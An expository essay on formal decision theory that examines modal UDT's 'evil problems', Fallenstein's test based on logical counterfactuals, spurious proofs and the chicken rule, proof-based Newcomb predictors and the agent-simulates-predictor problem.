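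Christiano argued that drnickbone's ten-box problem relies on a computational trick. To find the prize, a CDT agent has to work out what the UDT agent would do, so it has to think for strictly longer than the UDT agent. In his view, the CDT agent does better because this extra thinking tells it something the UDT agent doesn't know, not because it is wiser, and a UDT agent that learned what the CDT agent had decided could do just as well.

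The tables support this diagnosis. All the versions of modal UDT use the same decision rule and differ only in what they can prove. The stronger version always wins because it can prove something about the weaker version that the weaker version can't prove about itself. The theorem that Fallenstein proved at Christiano's suggestion also shows that modal UDT matches any rival on a fair problem once its axioms let it prove what the rival does and what outcome the rival gets.

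The rule "always take action 2" doesn't fit this description, because it wins without any thinking. But it wins only because the problem happens to suit it. If a problem simply gives the best outcome to action 1, this rule loses and every version of modal UDT wins. Choosing the right constant rule for each evil problem would require the extra thinking, because one would have to work out what the victim does. So Christiano seems right that losing to such a rule doesn't show that modal UDT chooses unwisely.

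His claim about telling the UDT agent what its rival decides is less secure, because the predictor can give the simulated agent the same information. Christiano himself noticed a version of Newcomb's problem where this happens. The probability that the big box contains the million equals the probability that a UDT agent takes one box after learning that a CDT agent takes two. He had wondered whether evil problems always need a sudden jump, as in the ten-box problem, where a tiny change in the victim's probabilities can move the prize to another box. This version of Newcomb's problem doesn't need one.

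Suppose the UDT agent takes one box with probability q, and box A contains the usual $1,000. Its expected payoff is $1,000,000q + $1,000(1 − q), which is highest when q is 1. It therefore always takes one box and gets $1,000,000, while the CDT agent takes both and gets $1,001,000. The UDT agent knows what the CDT agent does but can't profit by copying it, because the simulated agent would copy it too and box B would be empty.

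This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires the axioms to prove what the rival gets as well as what it does. That requirement matters because what the rival gets in an evil problem depends on what the victim does, which the victim's axioms can never prove. Suppose that φ is true and PA+φ proves what modal UDT with PA+φ does on its own evil problem. PA+φ could then also prove that some other action gets the best outcome, so by the theorem, modal UDT with PA+φ would get the best outcome. But as the victim, it gets the second-best outcome, so PA+φ can't prove what it does.

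By the theorem, for every fair problem there are axioms with which modal UDT succeeds. But no single choice of axioms works for every fair problem, because once the axioms are fixed, the problem-setter can build an evil problem from the finished agent. The designer therefore has to see the problem before choosing the axioms to be sure that they are strong enough.

*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes an "escalating" version of the agent that strengthens its axioms as it goes along, using PA+1 for its first proof search, PA+2 for its second, and so on. Later searches can use the fact that earlier ones failed, because each system proves the consistency of the ones before it. But the escalating version makes a fixed number of searches, so it is still a single modal decision theory with an evil problem of its own. With two actions and two outcomes, a calculation by levels shows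 that it takes the same action on this problem, at every level, as the PA+1 version takes on its own evil problem. The two versions therefore have the same evil problem, and the PA+2 version beats them both on it.

A more promising agent would read the formulas of the problem, count their nested boxes, and run modal UDT with a correspondingly strong system. By the argument above, it would get the best outcome on every provably extensional problem written in GL. This is consistent with Fallenstein's theorem about evil problems because the agent isn't a modal decision theory. A modal decision theory has one fixed list of formulas and can't inspect how the problem is written.

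This agent also has no evil problem in GL. If it had one with boxes nested d deep, it would use PA+d, and on its own evil problem the PA+d version takes action 2 at level d + 1 before settling on action 1. But in a problem with boxes nested only d deep, the rewarded action can't change after level d. Outside GL, though, the problem-setter isn't limited to formulas with a certain number of boxes. If the agent returns an action for any program she gives it, she can write a program that runs the agent on the program's own text and rewards any action except the one the agent returns.

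## Judging the agent by what it would have received had it acted otherwise

On modal UDT's evil problem, an agent that always takes action 2 gets the best outcome and modal UDT gets the second best. But whether modal UDT chose badly depends on what modal UDT itself would have received if it had taken action 2, not on what the other agent received.

Fallenstein distinguishes two kinds of counterfactual. A physical counterfactual describes what would have happened if a different agent had been in this one's place. We evaluate it by putting the other agent's formulas into the problem's slot and leaving everything else alone. In an evil problem, the victim's action therefore stays the same, so the other agent can act differently from the victim and win. A logical counterfactual describes what would have happened if this agent's procedure had returned a different action. The procedure would then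 have returned that action everywhere the universe computes it, including in the copy that the problem compares with the player.

The theorem that modal UDT does as well as any other agent, given strong enough axioms, uses physical counterfactuals. According to *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein, Soares and Easwaran also discussed logical counterfactuals, but chose the physical kind because it seemed easier to reason about. Fallenstein thinks the logical kind is probably what we really care about. Modal UDT also uses logical counterfactuals to choose its action, since it considers what follows if ModalUDT() returns a given action. The theorem therefore evaluates the agent with a different kind of counterfactual from the one the agent uses to choose.

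### What if a program had returned something else?

A deterministic program returns only one action, so it is logically impossible for it to return another. Philosophers call conditionals about impossible situations counterpossibles. Soares and Fallenstein point out in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that some of them seem to make sense. Most mathematicians doubt that P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. We can still describe how encryption on the internet would fail if P = NP, and the description would seem right even after someone proved that P ≠ NP. In ordinary logic, however, everything follows from a falsehood, so all such conditionals are equally true.

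Soares's attempt to judge agents by logical counterfactuals ran into this difficulty. In *A different angle on UDT*, he describes a program, GlobalUDT, that takes a universe and an agent and returns the best action available to the agent. Like modal UDT, it starts with the best outcome and looks for an action that provably implies it. Suppose the universe pays 3 for "high", 2 for "medium" and 1 for "low", and the agent is a program that always returns "low". PA proves that the agent doesn't return "medium", so it also proves that the agent gets 3 if it returns "medium". If GlobalUDT checks "medium" before "high", this spurious proof leads it to return "medium" as the best action.

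GlobalUDT gives the right answer about modal UDT, provided both use the same axioms. Soares notes that a version of GlobalUDT using set theory, which can prove that PA is consistent, would recommend bad actions to an agent that uses PA. This version could prove what the agent does, which would lead to spurious proofs about all the other actions.

Soares also doubted that there is any answer to what the "low" program would have received for returning "high", at least without more context. A reply below his post describes a universe that contains two copies of the program, one as the agent and one as something else. We could suppose that the program returned "high" by changing the agent, the other copy or both, and each choice gives a different result.

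### Fallenstein's test

Fallenstein's proposal adds a check for spurious proofs. Take a particular agent in a particular universe, and let A₁, A₂ and so on be the formulas for its actions and U₁, U₂ and so on the formulas for the outcomes. Action i leads to outcome j if

1. GL proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ, and
2. GL doesn't prove ¬Aᵢ.

In terms of levels, action i leads to an outcome if the agent takes i at one or more levels and that outcome occurs at all of them. Otherwise the test gives no answer. Either the agent doesn't take the action at any level, which Fallenstein describes as not having enough counterfactuals, or the outcome varies between the levels where it does, which makes the counterfactuals ambiguous.

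The "low" program doesn't return "high" at any level, so the test yields no result for "high", whereas GlobalUDT could yield a wrong one. Similarly, modal UDT takes one box at every level in Newcomb's problem, so we can't use the test to find out what it would have received for taking both.

For an example of ambiguity, suppose a problem gives the best outcome to action 1 if PA is consistent, and to action 2 if it isn't. This is also the evil problem of Slepnev's simple rule. Modal UDT takes action 1 on this problem at levels 0 and 2, and action 2 at every other level. Action 1 leads to the second-best outcome at level 0 and the best outcome at level 2, so its counterfactuals are ambiguous. Modal UDT proves that action 2 implies the second-best outcome, so it takes action 2. Fallenstein, who gave this example, expected modal UDT to prove nothing about either action and fall back on its default.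 The example still serves its purpose, because modal UDT does badly and the ambiguity is a sign that PA was too weak for us to expect anything better.

Fallenstein calls the agent and universe together "fully informative" if every action leads to some outcome. The agent is then optimal if no other action leads to a better outcome than the action it takes. Modal UDT is optimal in every fully informative case, because it searches for these implications from actions to outcomes, starting with the best outcome, and stops at the best one available. Newcomb's problem isn't fully informative for modal UDT, so Fallenstein extends the definition to cases where some action provably implies the best outcome. Modal UDT always gets the best outcome in those cases.

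Fallenstein concedes that this result is rather trivial. We are judging modal UDT by the same implications it used to choose, so passing the test is only weak evidence that it chose well. The test is more informative when it gives no answer, because we then know not to rely on the agent's choice.

### Modal UDT on its own evil problem

On its own evil problem, modal UDT takes each action at some level and always gets the second-best outcome. Every action therefore leads to that outcome, so by this test modal UDT could not have done better.

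An evil problem compares the agent with itself, so the agent would have lost whichever action it had taken. This is the main argument that a theory based on logical counterfactuals handles evil problems sensibly. The argument isn't specific to level 1, where modal UDT takes action 2, because PA can prove that the agent matches itself without proving which action it takes.

Fallenstein claims that the test matches this intuition about any agent on its own evil problem, but this is true only if the agent takes every action at some level. The rule "always take both boxes" never takes one box, so the test does not determine what it would have received by one-boxing.

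No test based only on the formulas could fill this gap, because the evil problem for the rule "always take both boxes" has the same formula as Newcomb's problem. If the rule had returned "one box", it would have received the million in Newcomb's problem, but in its evil problem the copy it is compared with would have done the same, and the rule would still have lost. Fallenstein makes a similar point about an agent that always takes its third action. The formulas for its actions are ⊥, ⊥ and ⊤, and when one of these symbols appears in the universe's formulas, we can't tell whether it stands for the agent or for something else.

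### Problem 1 in dollars

drnickbone's Problem 1, in which box B is full only if a simulated agent takes one box, shows how far apart the two counterfactuals can be. The formulas and calculations below follow Fallenstein's method but aren't Fallenstein's. Let modal UDT be the simulated agent. Let a₁ mean that the player takes only box B and a₂ that the player takes both boxes, and let b₁ and b₂ mean the same for the simulated agent.

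| Payoff | When the player gets it |
|---|---|
| $1,001,000 | a₂ ∧ b₁ |
| $1,000,000 | a₁ ∧ b₁ |
| $1,000 | a₂ ∧ b₂ |
| $0 | a₁ ∧ b₂ |

We fix b₁ and b₂ in the same way as we fix the victim's action in an evil problem, and the resulting problem is again provably extensional. When modal UDT is the player, it always does what the simulated agent does, so it can only get $1,000,000 or $1,000.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
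|---|---|---|---|
| Modal UDT's action | one box | both boxes | one box |
| Modal UDT's payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Payoff for an agent that always takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

As on its own evil problem, the agent tries each action once at the low levels, and from level 2 up it finds no proof that either action leads to the top payoff, here $1,001,000. It then looks for a way to get $1,000,000 and finds that taking one box implies this payoff.

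So modal UDT takes one box and gets $1,000,000. By Fallenstein's test, taking both boxes would have led to $1,000, so modal UDT made the right choice. By the physical comparison, it did $1,000 worse than an agent that always takes both boxes.

A version of modal UDT with stronger axioms can get the larger sum. If the predictor simulates the version that uses PA, the version that uses PA+1 takes both boxes from level 2 up and gets $1,001,000. It is in the same position as Bob in the commenters' example, who can take both boxes because the predictor simulated Alice.

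### Which comparison should count?

The case for the physical comparison is strongest when you are choosing which agent to use. Suppose the predictor has already simulated modal UDT and filled the boxes, and you can send any program to collect the money. You should send one that takes both boxes, because your choice of program doesn't affect what is in box B.

The physical comparison also never requires us to imagine a program returning something it doesn't return, and it exposes bad choices that Fallenstein's test misses. An agent that always picks "low" when "high" pays three times as much is obviously choosing badly, as we can see by comparing it with agents that pick "high". Fallenstein's test can't evaluate "high" for this agent, just as it can't evaluate one-boxing for an agent that always takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

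The argument for the logical comparison is that a choice is bad only if the chooser had a better one. An agent that always takes both boxes finds a million dollars in box B only because modal UDT takes one box. If modal UDT took both boxes too, box B would be empty and each agent would get $1,000. Modal UDT therefore can't get the extra $1,000 by doing the same.

A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* made this point with a version of Newcomb's problem that gives CDT agents a billion dollars whatever they choose. A TDT agent can't get the billion, but it should still leave with $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. In the commenter's terms, it can win as much as possible without "winning the most out of all possible agents".

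Lewis defended two-boxers similarly, arguing that they never had a choice about whether to have a million. A defender of modal UDT can reply that they did have a choice, because if a two-boxer's procedure had returned "one box", the predictor would have foreseen it and filled box B. This reply is consistent with the defence of modal UDT, since both rely on logical counterfactuals. But the defender must then give up the taunt "Why ain't you rich?", because it compares the winnings of different agents.

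That is a real difficulty for Yudkowsky and Soares if, as Schwarz reads them, they judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agents who follow it. By that standard, agents that always take both boxes do better than modal UDT in Problem 1.

The physical comparison is right for deciding which program to send, but the logical comparison is suited to judging whether modal UDT chose badly.

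On evil problems, the logical comparison favours modal UDT. But this result is only as reliable as our method of evaluating logical counterfactuals, and Fallenstein found a problem on which that method fails.

### Spurious proofs and playing chicken

The failure comes from the feature that protects modal UDT against spurious proofs. The standard example of the danger these proofs pose is the 5-and-10 problem, in which an agent can take $5 or $10 and should take $10. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) explains how an agent could end up with $5 if it looks for a proof of what each action pays, then takes the action with the higher proven payoff.

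1. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the $5.
2. Then PA proves that the agent doesn't take the $10, so PA also proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0".
3. If the agent finds this spurious proof before the genuine one, it compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5.
4. PA can carry out this reasoning, so PA proves that if the agent provably takes the $5, then it takes the $5.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes the $5. PA proves only true things, so the agent really does take it.

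Step 3 can't hold for every agent and every action, because a parallel argument would then prove that the agent takes the $10. It requires that the agent's search finds the spurious proof first and that PA can prove this.

Vladimir Nesov's remedy was the chicken rule, also called "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing payoffs, the agent takes any action it can prove it won't take.

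Benson-Tilsen also studied agents that go through the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order and record the first one they can prove. If such an agent looks first for a proof that taking the $10 pays $0, and first for a proof that taking the $5 pays $5, it takes the $5. In universes where PA can prove what each action pays, the only search order that guarantees the best choice starts with the highest possible payoff for every action. Modal UDT searches in this order, which gives it a built-in chicken rule.

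Benson-Tilsen doesn't consider this solution fully satisfactory. The agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and it might delete the rule if it could rewrite its code. The rule is also hard to adapt to agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious version makes an agent take any action it assigns probability zero, but this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal.

### A problem on which the test gives the wrong answer

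Fallenstein's counterexample is a variant of the 5-and-10 problem with two actions and three outcomes. Action 2 always brings the second-best outcome. Action 1 brings the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it brings the worst. In symbols:

- P₁(a) = a₁ ∧ ¬□¬a₁
- P₂(a) = a₂
- P₃(a) = a₁ ∧ □¬a₁

If an agent takes action 1, PA doesn't prove that it won't, because PA proves only true things. So every agent that takes action 1 gets the best outcome. Action 1 therefore seems clearly right, but modal UDT takes action 2.

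The proof uses Löb's theorem to establish the sentence S, A₁ → □¬A₁, which means "if modal UDT takes action 1, then PA proves that it doesn't".

1. Suppose PA proves S. By S, if the agent takes action 1, it meets the condition for the worst outcome, so PA proves A₁ → U₃.
2. PA proves A₂ → U₂ directly from the problem's definition, so modal UDT's search stops there if it hasn't stopped earlier. The agent therefore takes action 1 only if PA proves A₁ → U₁ or A₁ → U₂.
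3. Only one outcome can happen. If PA proves A₁ → U₃ and also proves A₁ → U₁ or A₁ → U₂, then PA proves ¬A₁.
4. So if PA proves S, then S is true. PA can carry out this argument itself, and by Löb's theorem PA proves S.

If modal UDT took action 1, then by S, PA would prove something false. So modal UDT takes action 2. Calculating by levels gives the same result.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
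|---|---|---|---|
| Does PA prove that modal UDT doesn't take action 1? | yes | no | no |
| Modal UDT's action | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Modal UDT's outcome | worst | second best | second best |
| Outcome for an agent that always takes action 1 | worst | best | best |

Modal UDT takes action 1 only at level 0, where PA proves everything, including that the agent won't take action 1. The fact that makes the agent take action 1 there also triggers the penalty. By Fallenstein's test, action 1 therefore leads to the worst outcome and action 2 to the second best. The case is fully informative, and modal UDT counts as optimal, so there is no sign that anything is wrong, as there was when the best action depended on PA's consistency and the result was ambiguous.

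The test's answer is hard to defend. Had modal UDT taken action 1, it would have received the worst outcome only if PA had proved that it wouldn't take that action. Even if we let other facts change along with the agent's action, we have no reason to suppose that PA would prove falsehoods.

Fallenstein considered whether this failure matters, given that evil problems already defeat modal UDT and that stronger axioms sometimes help. They do help here, since the PA+1 version always takes action 1 and gets the best outcome from level 1 up, but a similar problem that refers to provability in PA+1 defeats that version. Fallenstein also suspected, correctly, that the problem isn't provably extensional, which puts it outside the scope of the optimality theorem. At level 1, an agent that always takes action 1 gets the best outcome, while an agent that takes action 1 only if PA is consistent gets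 the worst. More seriously, the test counts modal UDT's choice as optimal when it seems to be a mistake.

The counterexample makes the test less trustworthy, but the argument about modal UDT's own evil problem survives it.

In the evil problem, PA proves that the agent gets the second-best outcome from the fact that the agent matches itself, and this proof works regardless of why the agent acts as it does. In the counterexample, the bad outcome follows from action 1 only because of the odd reason modal UDT takes that action at level 0.

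### Allowing stronger axioms in the test

In a comment on *Third-person counterfactuals*, Patrick LaVictoire suggested allowing stronger axioms in the test as well, since modal UDT needs them to beat evil problems. In his version, action i leads to outcome j if there is a true closed formula φ such that GL proves φ → (Aᵢ → Uⱼ) but doesn't prove φ → ¬Aᵢ. In terms of levels, we may ignore any where φ is false, as long as the agent takes action i at one of the remaining levels.

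Fallenstein liked the idea and replied that we need only consider consistency axioms, such as those of PA+1 and PA+2. Without this restriction, the revised test can give two answers to the same question. For example, on the evil problem built from the PA+1 version of modal UDT, the PA version takes action 2 at level 1, where it gets the best outcome, and at level 2, where it gets the second best. If φ is ¬□□⊥, we ignore levels 0 and 1, and action 2 leads to the second-best outcome. If φ is □□⊥ ∨ ¬□□□⊥, which is also true, we ignore only level 2, and action 2 leads to the best outcome.

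A consistency axiom removes all the levels below some point and none above it. With this restriction, an action the agent takes at only finitely many levels leads to the outcome at the highest of those levels. The next table applies both tests to the PA version of modal UDT, again by levels. Each row concerns the action modal UDT doesn't take.

| Problem | Action | Original test | Revised test | What an agent that always takes it gets |
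|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | no answer | no answer | $1,000 |
| Problem 1 | both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Its own evil problem | 2 | second best | second best | best |
| Action 1 wins if PA is consistent, action 2 if not | 1 | ambiguous | best | best |
| Evil problem of the PA+1 version | 2 | ambiguous | second best | best |
| Fallenstein's 5-and-10 problem | 1 | worst | worst | best |

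When the right action depends on whether PA is consistent, the revised test gives the right answer about action 1, where the original test gave none. The revised test is less convincing on the PA+1 version's evil problem. That problem doesn't refer to the PA version, so it isn't clear why the PA+1 version would have acted differently if the PA version had taken action 2. The original test's lack of an answer seems more reasonable there.

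Fallenstein suggested turning the revised test into an agent that searches for proofs in PA, moves to PA+1 if the counterfactuals are ambiguous, and continues in this way up to some limit. Fallenstein hoped that such agents would approach optimality by the revised standard as the limit rose, but did not work out the details.

The revision doesn't help with the 5-and-10 counterexample, because no choice of φ makes action 1 lead to the best outcome. Modal UDT takes action 1 only at level 0. If φ is true at level 0, action 1 leads to the worst outcome, as before. If φ is false there, the agent doesn't take action 1 at any of the remaining levels, so φ gives no answer about what action 1 leads to.

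## Problems that predict the agent by proof

In Fallenstein's 5-and-10 problem, the payoff for action 1 depends partly on what PA can prove about the agent. Newcomb's problem can have the same feature if the predictor looks for a proof of what the agent's program will return instead of running it. In the formulas for a universe that predicts the agent by proof, the agent's action appears inside a box, rather than outside every box as it does when the universe runs the agent. The theorem that modal UDT succeeds with strong enough axioms covers only provably extensional problems, and a problem that predicts the agent by proof may not be provably extensional.

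### A predictor who looks for proofs

Suppose the predictor fills box B exactly if PA proves that the agent will take only that box. She then leaves it empty for some agents that do take only box B. As in Fallenstein's counterexample to extensionality, an agent that always takes one box gets $1,000,000, while an agent that takes one box unless PA is inconsistent gets nothing. The problem still looks as fair as the original, because the predictor ignores the agent's theory and motives and never fills the box for a two-boxer, since PA proves only true statements.

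A problem can put a box around the agent's action and still be fair. If there are only two actions, for example, "PA proves that the agent takes action 1 or action 2" is true of every agent, so the condition doesn't distinguish between agents. In this problem, however, the box changes the payoff by a million dollars.

Modal UDT does badly against this predictor. The table shows the calculation level by level, with one-boxing as the first action on modal UDT's list.

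| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does PA prove that it takes one box? | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Modal UDT's action | one box | both boxes | both boxes | one box | default |
| Modal UDT's payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 or $1,000 |

By level 4, each action has led to two different payoffs, so neither action provably implies any payoff. All the searches fail and the agent falls back on its default. If the default is to take one box, it gets nothing, and if the default is to take both, it gets $1,000. Fallenstein and Soares ran the problem on their Haskell program and also found that modal UDT takes its default action. They had earlier reached a different result in a whiteboard proof, and found the mistake only after seeing the program's output.

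Stronger axioms don't help. The version with PA+1 goes through the same steps one level later, and so on up the series.

### Two universes that no modal theory can win

One might hope that some other modal decision theory handles such predictors well. Patrick LaVictoire, working with Marcello Herreshoff, showed that none can handle all of them. He described two universes, each with two actions and two outcomes:

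- In the first, the agent gets the good outcome exactly if PA proves that it takes action 1.
- In the second, the agent gets the good outcome exactly if PA proves that it doesn't take action 1, and so takes action 2.

Each universe is easy to win on its own. The rule "always take action 1" wins in the first, and "always take action 2" wins in the second. But no modal decision theory wins in both:

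1. A modal decision theory can use the outcome only inside boxes. At level 0 every box is true, whatever it contains, so the theory takes the same action in both universes there.
2. To win in the first universe, the theory needs PA to prove that it takes action 1. It must therefore take action 1 at every level, including level 0.
3. To win in the second universe, it must take action 2 at every level, including level 0.
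4. It can't do both, so it loses in at least one universe.

LaVictoire's own proof uses Gödel's second theorem. The decision theory can act differently in the two universes only if PA is consistent. Therefore, if PA could prove that the decision theory takes action 1 in one universe and action 2 in the other, PA would prove its own consistency.

Modal UDT wins in the first universe, where it takes action 1 at every level. The next table shows what it does in the second.

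| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal UDT's action | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Does PA prove that it takes action 2? | yes | no | no |
| Modal UDT's outcome | good | bad | bad |

So modal UDT really takes action 2, like the constant rule that wins in this universe, but still gets the bad outcome. It loses only because of what it does at levels 0 and 1. If the two universes ran the agent instead of searching for proofs about it, modal UDT would win in both.

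Before claiming that a theory has failed a problem, we need to check that the problem is fair. One way is to see whether two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. In the second universe, modal UDT and the constant rule take the same action but get different outcomes. The problem is therefore unfair, and modal UDT's result doesn't show that it chose the wrong action.

The impossibility result is also limited to modal theories. An agent that could read the universe's formulas could check which action the predictor is looking for and return that one. PA could prove that it does so, and the agent would win in both universes.

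### Giving the predictor stronger axioms

A commenter on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* asks what happens if LaVictoire's universes look for proofs in PA+100 instead of PA. PA+100 proves that PA is consistent, so the argument from Gödel's theorem no longer works. The commenter concludes that a single agent can win in both universes by doing one thing if its proof search succeeds and another if it fails. The commenter also conjectures that with N actions and one universe rewarding each action, some theory can win in all the universes if and only if the predictor uses at least PA+(N − 1).

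A calculation by levels indicates that this is wrong for modal decision theories. At every level up to 100, PA+100 is inconsistent and proves everything, so both universes give the good outcome. A theory's action at level 100 depends only on the outcomes at lower levels, so it takes the same action in both universes at that level. For PA+100 to prove that the theory takes an action, the theory must take it at level 100 and every level above. The theory therefore still loses in one of the universes.

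The post is about a conjecture by LaVictoire on escalating modal UDT, which strengthens its axioms with each search. The conjecture covers problems where the payoff depends in a simple way on what the agent does and on what a predictor can prove about it, and where the predictor's axioms are stronger than any the agent uses. LaVictoire conjectured that the predictor would always prove what the agent does, and that the agent would choose the best action on the assumption that the prediction is correct.

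The post refutes both halves with two environments in which action 2 always pays $5 and the payoff for action 1 depends on PA+100.

| What happens | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes action 1, and PA+100 proves that it takes action 2 | $10 | $0 |
| The agent takes action 1, and PA+100 doesn't prove that it takes action 2 | $0 | $10 |
| The agent takes action 2 | $5 | $5 |

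In the first environment, the agent first looks for a proof that action 1 pays $10. If it found one, it would take action 1, and PA+100 would then have to prove, falsely, that the agent takes action 2. PA+100 proves only true statements, so this search fails. The next two searches also fail, and then the agent finds a proof that action 2 pays $5 and takes it, earning the most any agent can get here.

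But PA+100 can't prove that the agent takes action 2. PA+100 is inconsistent at level 100, so at that level it proves everything, including that the agent takes action 2. This makes action 1 pay $10 at level 100 and every level below, so the agent's first search succeeds at level 100 and it takes action 1. The predictor therefore can't rule out that the agent will really take action 1, which refutes the first half of the conjecture.

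In the second environment, the agent again starts by looking for a proof that action 1 pays $10. Such a proof would have to show that PA+100 doesn't prove something false about the agent. The first search uses PA+1, which can't prove that PA+100 is consistent, so the search fails, and the agent again takes action 2 and gets $5. An agent that always takes action 1 gets $10. Escalating modal UDT therefore still chooses the worse action, even though this time the predictor does prove what it will do.

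The second environment is Fallenstein's 5-and-10 problem with PA+100 in place of PA. The agent's action appears inside a box, and GL can't prove the problem extensional. But PA+100 never proves that an agent takes action 2 when it takes action 1, so every agent that takes action 1 gets $10 and every agent that takes action 2 gets $5. The problem is therefore in fact fair, which shows that checking fairness takes more than looking at the position of the boxes. A defender of escalating modal UDT can say that the optimality theorem doesn't apply, but not that the problem is unfair. Modal UDT with PA+101 for all its searches would take action 1 and get the $10.

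The post suggests that a predictor can reliably predict modal UDT if it is given PA together with every true sentence of the form "all numbers pass this mechanical check". The consistency of PA is one such sentence, because it means that no number codes a proof of a contradiction. These axioms are enough because modal UDT's action depends only on which of its proof searches succeed. PA can prove that a successful search succeeds, and when a search fails, "this search never finds a proof" is one of the added sentences.

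### When the agent can predict the predictor

So far the predictor has been trying to work out what the agent will do. In "agent simulates predictor", a version of Newcomb's problem proposed by Gary Drescher, the agent can also work out what the predictor will do. The predictor understands the agent's decision theory and knows how much computing power the agent has, but can't simulate the agent in detail. The agent can simulate the predictor completely.

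A UDT agent simulates the predictor and learns whether box B is full. It then treats the prediction as fixed and takes both boxes, since that pays $1,000 more either way. The predictor can follow this reasoning without simulating the agent, so she leaves box B empty. The agent gets $1,000, and would have done better with less computing power or a decision theory that predictably takes one box.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes this precise by comparing two cases. One side uses PA and can search through all its proofs. The other side uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but can search only proofs up to some very large length. ZFC is stronger and can prove that what PA proves about numbers is true. In both cases the predictor looks for a proof that the agent takes one box or a proof that it takes both, and leaves box B empty if she finds neither.

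| | Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent's choice | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | ZFC, limited length | PA, no limit | one box | $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | PA, no limit | ZFC, limited length | both boxes | $1,000 |

When the agent uses ZFC, it can prove that the predictor will be right. If PA proves that the agent takes one box, ZFC can infer that it does. Conversely, if the agent takes one box, its computation is finite, so PA can verify the result step by step. The agent can therefore prove that taking one box pays $1,000,000. It can't prove that either action pays $1,001,000, so it takes one box.

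When the agent and predictor swap systems, so that the agent uses PA and the predictor uses ZFC, the agent can verify the predictor's finite computation in PA. If box B is full, PA proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, and the agent takes both. If box B is empty, PA proves that taking both pays $1,000 and doesn't prove that either action pays more, so the agent again takes both. The predictor can prove all of this in ZFC, so she leaves the box empty.

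The result doesn't depend on limiting the length of proofs. *Agent simulates predictor using second-level oracles*, which credits the idea to Jessica Taylor, gets the same two outcomes when the ZFC side has a halting oracle. The other side then uses PA with all the true "every number passes" sentences, which requires a more powerful oracle.

A commenter on the first of these posts suggests that taking both boxes may be right, because the agent's axioms don't establish that the predictor's system is consistent, so from the agent's point of view the prediction might be wrong. The commenter still worries that the agent proves that taking one box pays nothing without also proving that it pays $1,000,000. If it proved both, we could dismiss them as spurious proofs about an action it won't take.

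### Is that problem fair?

Chris Leong raised this question in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* He accepts that Newcomb's problem is fair, because the prediction depends only on what the agent decides. In Drescher's version, the predictor can follow only agents with simple enough algorithms, so the prediction also depends on how the agent reaches its decision.

By the extensional definition, Leong is right. In the ZFC version, an agent that always takes one box finds $1,000,000 because the predictor easily proves what it will do, but an agent that takes one box after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow finds nothing. One respondent similarly noted that the problem doesn't fit any of the three classes of fair problem he had defined for UDT, which he regards as basically equivalent: single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability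 logic. None of them covers ordinary programs without oracles, for which he had found no satisfactory definition of fairness.

Another respondent thought a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one. He traced Drescher's problem to a bargaining game between a human and a UDT agent that can simulate her. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The human reasons that the agent will predict her choice, so she writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, so it gets $1 and the human gets $9, even though the agent is the better predictor.

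Leong replied that real life can be unfair. He also suspected that a theory that does well on such problems must do badly on others. The respondent disagreed, because one could combine two theories by first identifying the kind of problem and then using whichever theory suits it. This seems possible in principle, but the predictor would have to be able to prove that the combined theory chooses one box, so the step that identifies the problem would have to be simple enough for her to follow.

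A third respondent described a setting in which the problem is fair after all. The agent faces a long series of these problems, and both it and the predictor have a record of the earlier ones. The predictor is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and learns from patterns among them. If the agent keeps following the same policy, the predictor eventually learns it, whatever the agent's source code looks like, so only the policy affects the predictions in the long run. This is a reasonable standard for an agent with a long record, but it doesn't make a single encounter fair when the predictor has nothing to learn from and can't follow the agent's reasoning.

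## Other decision theories on the same test

Decision theories that don't use provability logic also have evil problems. How a theory reasons about its own evil problem depends on what it assumes the victim does when the agent imagines acting differently. In most examples that philosophers discuss, the predictor forecasts whoever is playing, so applying their analyses to problems where it forecasts a fixed victim is an inference. But the two cases look alike to an agent who knows that the victim is an exact copy of itself.

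### CDT can't settle on an action

Suppose a problem-setter runs a CDT agent on a problem with two options, then pays $100 to anyone who takes the option that agent didn't take. When a CDT agent plays, it can't affect the earlier run's choice, so it treats that choice as fixed but unknown. If p is its probability that the earlier run chose option 1, then option 2 is worth $100p and option 1 is worth $100(1 − p). When p is above one half, option 2 looks better. But the agent knows that the earlier run followed the same reasoning, so as it leans towards option 2, it should expect that the earlier run chose option 2 as well, and then option 1 looks better.

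The same instability appears in Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper popularized. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, Death tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man can stay, or he can flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to him, but Death is a perfect predictor and will be in whichever city the man chooses. Under CDT, if the man expects to stay, he thinks Death will be in Damascus, so he wants to flee. If he expects to flee, he wants to stay.

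Yudkowsky and Soares list four ways this could end. He could keep believing he will stay in Damascus even as he rides to Aleppo. He could revise his beliefs until Death arrives, or give up after some number of revisions. Or he could reach a state of uncertainty in which both cities look equally good, the solution Joyce defends.

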